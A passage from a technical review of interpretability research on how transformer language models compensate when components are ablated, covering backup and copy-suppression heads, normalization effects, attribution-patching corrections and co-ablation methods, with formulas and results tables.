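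Patrawala and colleagues then scaled a layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the similarity became positive, most clearly in the early layers, which means the next layer wrote part of what was missing. The same layer can therefore appear to erase an earlier layer's contribution in the intact model and to replace it after an ablation. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this response may be unrelated to the ordinary correction.

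A linear approximation of the next layer's response showed that this layer cancels some directions of the earlier layer's output almost completely and amplifies others by about half. The earlier layer's direct effect can therefore overstate some parts of its contribution and understate others.

These results don't measure compensation in the earlier sense. A cosine similarity covers every direction of the residual stream, and most of those directions may not affect the answer's logit. GPT-2 also has plenty of compensation without this pattern between neighboring layers, so the pattern can't be the general cause of compensation. The pattern does show that in most of the newer model families studied, interpreting a layer's output as if it stayed in the stream is risky even without an intervention.

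### Compensation in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the gap between direct effect and ablation damage on IOI sentences in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They zero-ablated heads that attend to the right name and promote it, much as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. Because the heads contribute different amounts, they made the models comparable by removing heads, and scaling down the last one where necessary, until the lost direct contribution was about 0.8 logits in every model.

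The "Less suppression" column and the two after it split the compensation by source. "Less suppression" is the change in two heads per model whose weights indicate that they suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. The next two columns cover all other heads and the MLPs. The values are logits averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Less suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalization | Total drop |
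|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The two smallest models are real instances of the toy example. Both lose 0.80 of direct contribution, and both end up slightly better at the task than before the ablation. In the 410M model, most of the compensation comes from suppression ending, which means that much of the direct contribution never reached the output. In the 1B model, most of it comes from other heads contributing more. The first and last columns alone don't distinguish these two cases.

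Some labels may be wrong, because a head that opposes the right name without passing the test on its weights would count among the other heads. Some of what looks like backup could therefore be erasure. Backup and erasure can also occur together. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the model restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from less suppression and 0.51 from other heads and MLPs.

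The three smaller Pythia models restored more than they lost, while the 2.8B model restored 46% and the two largest about 32%. McGrath and colleagues found 70% in a model about as large as Pythia-6.9B, but they removed whole layers and used factual prompts, and there is no reason to expect one percentage to hold across models and tasks. The comparison also includes only one training run of each Pythia size, so the differences between sizes may partly reflect the particular runs. Still, a similar trend appeared in OPT, another family of models, when Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by storing their weights at 4-bit precision. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest.

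That experiment also showed that compensation can occur without deleting a component. Ten heads of Pythia-410M still worked when reduced to 4-bit precision with a deliberately crude scheme. They lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

Compensation may also depend on training with hierarchical data. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) found compensation in a model trained on natural text and in models trained on sentences from a formal grammar, but not in one trained on N-gram data, where each word depends only on the few words before it.

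Gupta and colleagues then froze the responding heads at their clean outputs and let everything after them recompute. In the 12B model, the heads outside the suppression group had restored a net 0.07, yet freezing the 34 that responded most strongly increased the damage by 0.30. The net change in direct effects had understated how much these heads reduced the damage, perhaps because other heads' direct effects changed in the opposite direction.

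In the 1B model, a single head accounted for nearly all of the positive response, but freezing it raised the damage by only 0.10. With the suppression heads frozen too, the logit difference fell by 0.82, about equal to the direct contribution that the ablation removed. The suppression heads had hardly changed in the ordinary ablation, but they evidently subtract less when the backup head cannot respond. A component that shows no response to an ablation may therefore still be able to compensate for it.

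Freezing both groups in the 2.8B model caused a drop of 1.77 logits, twice the direct contribution of the ablated heads. Part of this drop may come from the unusual mixture of frozen and recomputed outputs. But it suggests that the ordinary gap of 0.41 in that model was the net effect of a much larger repair, partly offset by substantial breakage.

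## Where the compensation comes from

Researchers have traced compensation to the final normalization, neurons that erase earlier output, heads that suppress a prediction, and the softmax inside attention. None of these mechanisms requires another component to take over the lost function the way a backup head does.

### The final normalization

Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalization by studying attention heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where nothing else can compensate.

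The formula behind direct logit attribution, Y = w·z/σ, applies here with Y as the right token's logit relative to the vocabulary average. Ablating a head removes some vector h from the final stream z and changes its scale from σ to σ'. If D = w·h/σ is the head's direct effect, the new logit is

Y' = w·(z − h)/σ' = (σ/σ')(Y − D)

Subtracting Y gives Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change:

Y' − Y = (σ/σ' − 1)Y − (σ/σ')D

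Suppose the scale ratio σ/σ' is 1.02, the logit is 15, and the ablation changes the direct effect by −0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = +0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit drops by only 0.21 and the compensation is 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect because normalization multiplies everything left in the stream.

The ratio is above 1 whenever the ablation shrinks the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this happens because when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too, so removing the head's output shortens the sum. They tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same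 layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's direct effect on that logit was positive.

The paper estimates that, across several models, normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because the calculation caps each token's percentage at 100, and normalization often restored more than the whole direct effect. An average of 30% could therefore mean full restoration on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. The paper also calls the 30% a share of compensation, but the calculation divides by the direct effect.

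Ahmad and colleagues found a far smaller role for normalization in a task where models judge whether a statement is true. They set the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict to their values on a matched statement of the opposite kind, then measured how much other neurons' contributions changed. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they audited. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B worked against the right verdict by 1.42 logits before the swap and supported it by 0.47 afterward. Rescaling can't cause this reversal because it multiplies a contribution by a positive number.

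Much of the gap between these percentages comes from their different denominators. In the worked example, the 2% rescaling changes a remaining logit of 14.5 by about 0.29, which is more than half of the head's direct effect of 0.5. For the Gemma neuron, a 2% rescaling would act only on the neuron's own 1.42 logits, changing them by about 0.03, which is less than 2% of the observed change of 1.89.

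The amount of compensation also depends on the outcome measure. With a logit difference, Y in the formula is the gap between two answers' logits, which is usually much smaller than the gap between the right token's logit and the average logit. On an IOI sentence with a logit difference of 3.56, the same ratio and direct effect would give compensation of only 0.06. This fits the Pythia results on IOI, where normalization restored 0.01 to 0.12 logits.

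The interventions also differ. Adding a vector c to the stream changes its squared length to

‖z + c‖² = ‖z‖² + 2z·c + ‖c‖²

When Ahmad and colleagues push a neuron toward the opposite verdict, the middle term is negative because c opposes the stream's current direction. The last term grows with the square of the push, so a large enough push makes the stream longer. With pushes several times the natural difference between the two statements, the scale ratio on true statements fell to 0.93 in Gemma and 0.89 in Qwen2.5, so normalization weakened contributions instead of amplifying them. Ahmad and colleagues don't extend this result to deletion, where they expect the stream to shrink and still recommend freezing the normalization.

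*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backup heads by measuring which heads matter more once the name movers are removed. It reports that freezing normalization sharpens the backup signal in GPT-2 small. If rescaling had produced the signal, freezing should have weakened it. A likely reason the signal sharpens is that rescaling multiplies the contributions of backup heads and irrelevant heads by the same factor, so removing it makes the two easier to tell apart.

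Normalization can therefore explain much of the gap between a head's direct effect and its ablation damage, particularly with zero ablation and a single token's logit as the outcome. It can't explain why particular heads and neurons change their outputs. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization, which takes almost no extra work, or avoiding zero ablation.

### Neurons that erase

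Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons behind the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in MLP layers. In Pythia-160M they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and picked out the tokens where that layer compensated most. On each token they then found the neuron whose contribution rose most. That neuron typically had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer's total effect almost always favored the correct token, so measuring only that total would have hidden the erasure.

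A few neurons produce much of this compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 of Llama-7B on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of that effect by itself in more than 40% of cases. But choosing the top neuron separately for each token makes the compensation look more concentrated than it is, because the largest of 11,008 changes will look big whatever causes it.

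The rest of the layer also responds. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons barely change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's compensation. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was an erasing neuron on average, so some of the others must have added support they didn't provide before.

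The neurons involved also vary from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11, no neuron was in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined. To remove this source of compensation, a researcher would have to freeze the whole MLP or identify the neurons again for each prompt, rather than freeze a fixed list.

### Heads that suppress a prediction

Attention heads can erase too, and the mechanism is known in detail for one of them. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examines head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. On ordinary text, this head mainly keeps the model from repeating earlier words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

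McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains by deleting everything else the head does. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's output distribution over a large sample of web text.

In the IOI task, the name movers supply the prediction that triggers suppression, so removing them leaves less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues showed this by replacing what the negative heads received from the name movers with values from sentences about unrelated people. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 then attended almost equally to Mary and John, with differences of 0.08 and 0.0006 respectively.

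To measure how much the negative heads contribute to compensation, researchers ablated the name movers and recorded the change in every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, and this part of the compensation is erasure.

Suppression heads can also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 suppresses predictions in the same way as head 10.7, one layer later. If 10.7 is ablated, the prediction it would have suppressed remains, and 11.10 often suppresses it instead. Ablation can therefore understate the importance of a component that suppresses the right answer.

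Backup heads do the opposite. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and raise its logit when they attend to it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to Mary. McDougall and colleagues also found this pattern in the weights, by calculating how a name mover's output would change each later head's attention to 141 names.

It is less clear what information in the residual stream the backup heads respond to. If they responded only to whether the model was already predicting "Mary", they should be sensitive to the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit. But when McDougall and colleagues removed only that part from the backup heads' queries, most of these heads hardly changed. They also added just that part of head 9.9's output to the queries, in increasing amounts. The negative heads attended to Mary more, as expected,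 but the backup heads' attention to Mary didn't show the expected decline. Some other part of the name movers' output must suppress the backup heads, and McDougall and colleagues did not identify it. Even the negative heads depend partly on information other than the part that raises Mary's logit.

### Attention weight that moves elsewhere

Compensation can also happen within a single attention head. Softmax turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1, so if an intervention lowers one score, weight shifts to the other positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

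Suppose a text mentions Mary twice and John once. An attention head that copies names gives each mention of Mary a weight of 0.49 and gives John 0.02. Each unit of weight on Mary adds 1 to the outcome, and weight on John adds nothing, so the outcome is 0.98. Removing the score for the first mention of Mary shifts nearly all of its weight to the second mention, and the outcome falls by only about 0.02. Removing only the second mention's score has the same effect. Removing both scores sends all the weight to John, and the outcome falls by 0.98.

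This is another OR gate, but it needs no second component. Freezing every other head would not remove the effect, because the redistribution happens inside the head that uses the scores. The effect matters most for components that work by influencing later attention, such as those that write the information a head's keys read at one of the two mentions.

The same thing happens to gradients. Let aⱼ be the score for position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the change in the outcome per unit of weight there. Edin and colleagues derive

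∂Y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × sum over k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

For the first mention of Mary, the gradient with respect to its score is 0.49 × [0.49 × (1 − 1) + 0.02 × (1 − 0)], or about 0.01, even though the gradient with respect to its weight is 1. Raising the score takes weight mostly from an equally useful position, so the gain and loss nearly cancel.

Edin and colleagues searched for this pattern among the most important 1% of attention weights in several models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gⱼ values. Every input had cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each separately. The counts depend on the cutoffs and don't measure how much of a model's total compensation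 comes from this pattern.

### When gradients stand in for patching

Researchers often estimate patching effects from gradients, because patching every component takes too many runs. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching estimates all the noising effects on a pair of prompts with two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

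TIE ≈ [M(a) − M(a')] · ∂Y/∂M

The method takes the gradient from the clean run, so it assumes that the outcome changes at the same rate all the way to M(a'). In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two situations where the method misses important components.

In one case, the attention weights are saturated. If a head puts almost all its weight on one position, a tiny change to a query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, while a full patch can move the attention to another position. Kramár and colleagues' correction recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the later computation. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, the correction recovered most of the attention queries and keys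 that the ordinary estimate had missed.

The other problem comes from compensation. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 2 and its effect through later layers is −1.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, it estimates the total as 2 − 1.995 = 0.005, which is 20 times too small. A modest error in either part can make the neuron drop out of a ranking.

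Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one later layer at a time, which amounts to freezing that layer at its clean output. They repeat the estimate for each layer and average the absolute values, since opposing effects are less likely to cancel in every estimate. This takes one backward pass per layer. The estimates improved greatly for three of the most badly underestimated neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with indirect effects cancelling most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts.

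*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to how the later network responds and little to nonlinearity at the patched component. If so, recomputing the attention softmax fixes only part of the problem. The paper adds a second-order correction that uses the Hessian to account for how the gradient changes as the patch proceeds. It computes the Hessian's product with one vector, which avoids building the whole matrix. A screening step applies this correction only to components whose first estimate looks unreliable. The paper reports better accuracy in models of up to 9 billion parameters when a single token of the prompt is changed.

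All these corrections are meant to reproduce what patching would measure. Even a perfect estimate of a noising effect is small when later computation compensates. Kramár and colleagues accept this, since they treat the noising effect as the quantity to estimate and note that direct effects take little computation to measure separately.

Edin and colleagues have a different aim. Their method tries to estimate what would happen if several interacting parts changed together, and it alters the backward pass in three ways:

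- It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before differentiating the softmax. This flattens the weights, so positions with different content count for more.
- It holds the normalization scale fixed.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

In the softmax rule given in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the forward run keeps the ordinary weights, and only the gradient uses the flattened ones. In the example with two mentions of Mary, this raises the gradient from about 0.01 to 0.02, but the rule still cannot detect that removing both mentions would cause a drop of 0.98.

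Halving the gradient estimate corrects a double count. If an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full product once through the query and again through the key. Edin and colleagues concede that dividing by two is crude when a component affects the query and the key unequally.

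On a benchmark that scores circuits by how much of the model's performance they retain, the combined method averaged 2.13. Ordinary attribution patching of connections averaged 0.93, and the best competing gradient method tested on every task averaged 1.56. On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, patching each connection exactly scored slightly higher than the combined method, 2.30 against 2.24. In Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 1.21 and the gradient method scored 2.02.

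The softmax correction seems to contribute little to the improvement. Edin and colleagues removed each change separately and ran a related test, which ranks input words and measures how far the model's prediction falls without the top ones. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the softmax correction, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the frozen normalization. Attention self-repair may well be common, but these results aren't evidence that correcting for it matters much. Estimating a joint change is also the wrong goal if the component under study affects only one of the scores.

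Gradients from the intact model may also fail to reveal a backup that does nothing in that model. Gong and colleagues tested how well gradient scores identified the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary attribution patching scored 0.650, and the version that blocks one layer at a time scored 0.665. When they compared gradient scores before and after removing the name movers, the result rose to 0.938.

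### Why models compensate at all

Models compensate surprisingly well for ablated heads, given that ordinary training doesn't ablate heads. One possible explanation is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors redundant components.

Dropout can't be the general cause, because McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2, which was trained with dropout. Dropout may strengthen compensation in some models, but this comparison can't show whether it does, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to produce logits, while the Pythia models use two.

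Some compensation is probably a by-product of mechanisms that help the intact model, so the model need not have learned to handle ablations. Normalization rescales the stream on every prompt, whether or not a head is missing. Copy suppression improves ordinary predictions, and McDougall and colleagues suggest that it may have developed to curb either naive copying or overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident on balance.

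Backup heads need a different explanation, and Rushing and Nanda discuss one called the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. For instance, several heads might be able to copy a name. The first to detect that the sentence needs one copies it and adds a signal to the residual stream that the name has been copied. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head copies the name instead.

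The backup name movers fit this account fairly well. They copy names on some ordinary text, so they aren't reserved for emergencies. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the name movers normally read, they started copying the name too. (This is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP in between, so it is a drastic test.)

Rushing and Nanda also added heads' own outputs back into their inputs, to test the hypothesis that a head contributes less when its input already contains its output. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium did contribute less, and the reduction grew as they scaled the addition from one to three to five times the original output. But some other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis doesn't predict, and others showed a mixture of both responses.

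The iterative inference hypothesis also doesn't fit earlier steps in a computation well, such as those of the previous-token and induction heads, which apparently lack backups. The S-inhibition heads have to act after the heads that detect the repeated name and before the name movers, and a later layer can't easily repeat such a sequence. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for late heads that write an answer directly than for heads that prepare information for others. Even for late heads, it doesn't predict how much of the loss a later layer should restore, so it is hard to test against the measured amounts.

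## Experiments that remove several components together

Experiments that remove one component at a time tend to miss backup heads. Researchers look for these heads by removing a group of components together and checking which other components' effects have changed.

### The discovery of the backup name movers

Every kind of head in the IOI circuit seemed to have several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three they knew about together, using a separate average for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only about 5%.

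With the name movers removed, they used path patching to measure every head's direct effect again. Heads that had contributed only slightly to the right name were now the main contributors. The negative name movers suppressed the right name less, and one of them, head 10.7, now contributed to it.

Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup name movers" to eight heads that didn't belong to another group and whose direct effect after the knockout was above 2%. They call this choice arbitrary, and the eight heads behave in different ways:

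- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to names and copy them much as the name movers do.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend about equally to Mary and John, and copy both.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and promotes "John".
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against the name. (The paper's main text describes a head that copies this "John" instead.)

The 2% cutoff applies to a head's effect after the knockout. A head could therefore pass it without having become any more important.

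### When separate effects do not add up

Let D(A) be the drop in the outcome from ablating or noising component A, and D(A, B) the drop from doing this to A and B together. The cross-component interaction is the part of the joint drop that the separate drops leave out:

xINT(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues study the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes a range of years. They measure the average logit of the endings that make the second year later than the first, minus the average logit of the other endings. Mean-ablating MLP 1 lowers this difference by 0.374, mean-ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216. When MLP 2 is already ablated, ablating MLP 1 lowers the difference by 1.107 − 0.517 = 0.590 instead of 0.374.

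A positive interaction means that each component's effect increases when the other is missing. Earlier work described these MLPs mostly as a chain in which each one relies on those before it. In a chain, ablating an early MLP removes input that later ones rely on, which reduces their effect, so the interaction is negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions between MLP 0 and each of the next three MLPs, but they also found that MLP 2 partly compensates for MLPs 1 and 3.

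The cross-component interaction, xINT, has the opposite sign convention to a single component's INT. If B is the whole bypass of A, noising both gives the counterfactual run, and xINT(A, B) equals −INT(A). For an OR gate, INT is −1 and the xINT of its two inputs is +1.

The definition also applies to groups. Gong and colleagues found that, on IOI sentences, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is 0.72, so the backups' joint effect rises from 0.30 to 1.02 once the name movers are ablated. The effects of ablating random sets of the same size were roughly additive.

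With more than two components, there can be an interaction in every subset. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for any set C,

D(C) = sum of D(M) over the components M in C + sum of xINT(T) over the subsets T of C with two or more members

For three components, the highest interaction is what remains after accounting for single components and pairs:

xINT(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

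Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer. Removing one or two of them then has no effect, so all three pairwise interactions are zero and a search over pairs would find nothing. The whole effect is a three-way interaction, which appears only when all three heads are removed together.

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of just ten IOI heads. For each head, they measured how much adding it to each combination of the other nine improved the prediction. Adding name mover 9.6 made the prediction worse for at least one combination.

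Aghilar and colleagues argue that two heads can duplicate each other in one context and depend on each other in another, and that one signed number per pair hides this difference. Their proof uses an output that is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1. The three inputs together determine the output, but knowing only one or two gives no information about it. Several standard indices, which start with no known inputs and add them, therefore assign zero to every pair even though every input is essential.

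Researchers can also estimate interactions from a limited selection of subsets. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) fits a model with a term for each component and, if needed, a term for each pair, then checks its predictions on interventions left out of the fit. On IOI, of the three pairs of groups tested, including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers, the pair involved in erasure, improved those predictions the most. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, the terms for individual components explained 98.3% of the variance, and adding pair terms brought no detectable improvement.

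A joint ablation can also change an answer that no single ablation changes when the components' effects simply add, with no interaction. If an answer leads by 2 logits and ten heads each add 0.3 to that lead, removing one head leaves a lead of 1.7, while removing all ten leaves a deficit of 1. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that takes images as well as text, no single head's ablation changed the answer on 85.5% of the examples where ablating a group of 21 heads did. Single ablations still reduced the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the changed answers are not by themselves evidence of compensation.

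### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Gong and colleagues made the search for backups systematic with a method they call conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set ablated too, and scores the head by the difference:

growth = E(effect with the primary set ablated) − E(effect in the intact model)

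Here E is the size of a change in the model's output. Gong and colleagues take the change in every token's logit, compute the variance of these changes with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, and average over prompts. This measure covers the whole output distribution, so it can be computed without a correct answer for each prompt. It doesn't distinguish better outputs from worse ones, so a head that starts to harm the output can score as high as one that starts to improve it.

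Suppose ablating a backup shifts the logits by 0.1 (as a standard deviation) in the intact model and by 0.6 without the primary set. Its growth is 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35. An irrelevant head whose ablation shifts them by 0.1 in both cases scores 0. But a head whose effect goes from 2.0 to 2.1 scores 0.41, more than the backup, because E is the square of the shift. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them avoids this problem, but the ratio is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

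Why is the second ablation necessary? Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to distinguish from irrelevant heads by measuring each head separately in the intact model. In their construction, q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is the activation of a backup. The output is

Y = q + (1 − q)b

An irrelevant head n doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model, q, b and n are all 1, and setting either the backup head b or n to 0 leaves Y at 1. The slope of Y with respect to b is 1 − q, which is 0, as is the slope for n. The two heads therefore have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, so any score built only from these is the same for both. Once the primary set is removed, Y equals b, so ablating b removes the whole output, while ablating n still has no effect.

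The proof covers only information about one head at a time. It doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model by comparing heads with each other or by looking at what they attend to. Real backups also don't have to be perfectly dormant.

In the decomposition over subsets, the change in a head's effect after removing the primary set equals the sum of all interactions that involve the head and at least one member of that set. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions for each candidate head: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method measures only their sum, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

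Scoring the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small takes 283 forward evaluations, plus the shared run of the intact model. Measuring each candidate's pairwise interactions with the name movers takes 567 evaluations and omits interactions in the larger groups. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the full method took six minutes on one GPU.

### Recovering the documented backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the score ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidate heads. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, so 0.5 is chance.

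| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth, counting pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| Growth | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects | 0.984 |
| Correlation of output size with the name movers', intact model | 0.93 |
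| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

Comparing the two states works far better than measuring only in the ablated model, which also gives high ranks to heads that were already important before the ablation. Interactions among more than two components add little here. Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top of the list contains many errors, because only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups. Four of these are among the eight heads with the highest growth, and six are among the top 20.

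The last two rows show that the intact model contains evidence about backups, but the attention score requires already knowing how name movers behave. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, gives a reason for caution about correlation. Xu grouped heads that tend to be active together, then ablated each group jointly. In two models of about a billion parameters, this did more damage than ablating matched random heads, but in a third model, OLMoE, it improved predictions. Xu concludes that being active together only suggests that heads form a circuit, and that joint ablation has to confirm it.

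The documented labels could favor the growth score, since Wang and colleagues also found these heads by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build a second reference set of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names, but contribute little directly. Three are documented backups, and the other two are heads 11.1 and 11.6. The growth score reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, so its success doesn't depend on how Wang and colleagues chose their labels.

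Another concern is that any sufficiently damaging ablation might expose the same heads. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to task performance, change in the output distribution, and depth in the model. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averaged only 0.40. The recovered backups are therefore specific to the name movers.

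Because of this specificity, the analyst must know which heads to remove before the method can find their replacements. A partial list can be enough, since one name mover alone gives an AUC of 0.94. Including the wrong heads does more harm. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.74, and using the S-inhibition heads instead gives 0.69.

### Testing whether the recovered heads do the repair

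A high growth rank doesn't prove that a head compensates for an ablation. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then froze the eight heads with the highest growth at their intact outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random sets lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. The growth score thus finds heads whose response helps maintain the logit difference, including some that Wang and colleagues didn't label as backups.

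A larger drop in this test doesn't mean that a set of heads is a better list of backups. Freezing the eight heads whose activity correlates most with that of the name movers produces a drop of 1.97. Freezing the eight whose direct contribution changes most produces a drop of 1.62, and that set often includes negative name mover 10.7. If 10.7 is frozen, it keeps suppressing "Mary" as strongly as it did when the name movers were promoting that name. The test therefore measures the end of erasure as well as compensation by backups.

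The documented backups account for only about half of the response among heads when the name movers are removed. The removal takes away 2.52 logits of direct contribution. The direct contribution of the eight backups then rises from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition behind such responses is already present in the intact model.

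In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight recovered heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the recovered ones, although the researchers describe the match as close. The output distributions matched better, so the recovered heads seem to share some of the documented backups' function without being equivalent to them.

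### Weaker results beyond IOI

Outside this task, no comparable list of backups exists. Gong and colleagues instead measured each head's repair directly. They removed a primary set of heads, then froze one head alone and measured the further loss. They used four primary sets in GPT-2 small: name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. They measured IOI performance for the first two sets, and how well the model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens for the other two. They tested three variants of each set, for a total of twelve comparisons.

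The rank correlation between growth and measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12, but its mean was only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). It averaged 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate-token heads. The correlation may be weak partly because of the many heads that repair almost nothing, whose order is mostly noise. Even so, the score poorly predicts how much a particular head repairs, including on the task where it recovers the labels well.

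In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten more chosen by growth. This did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, and more than removing the next ten induction heads in five of them. Averaged over model families, however, removing heads chosen by growth did 6.70 times the damage of removing random heads, about the same as the 6.86 times for heads chosen by the best gradient score from the intact model. These results support looking for further heads after a first ablation, but they don't show that measuring growth is the best way to choose them.

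### Which "backups" respond to the missing name movers

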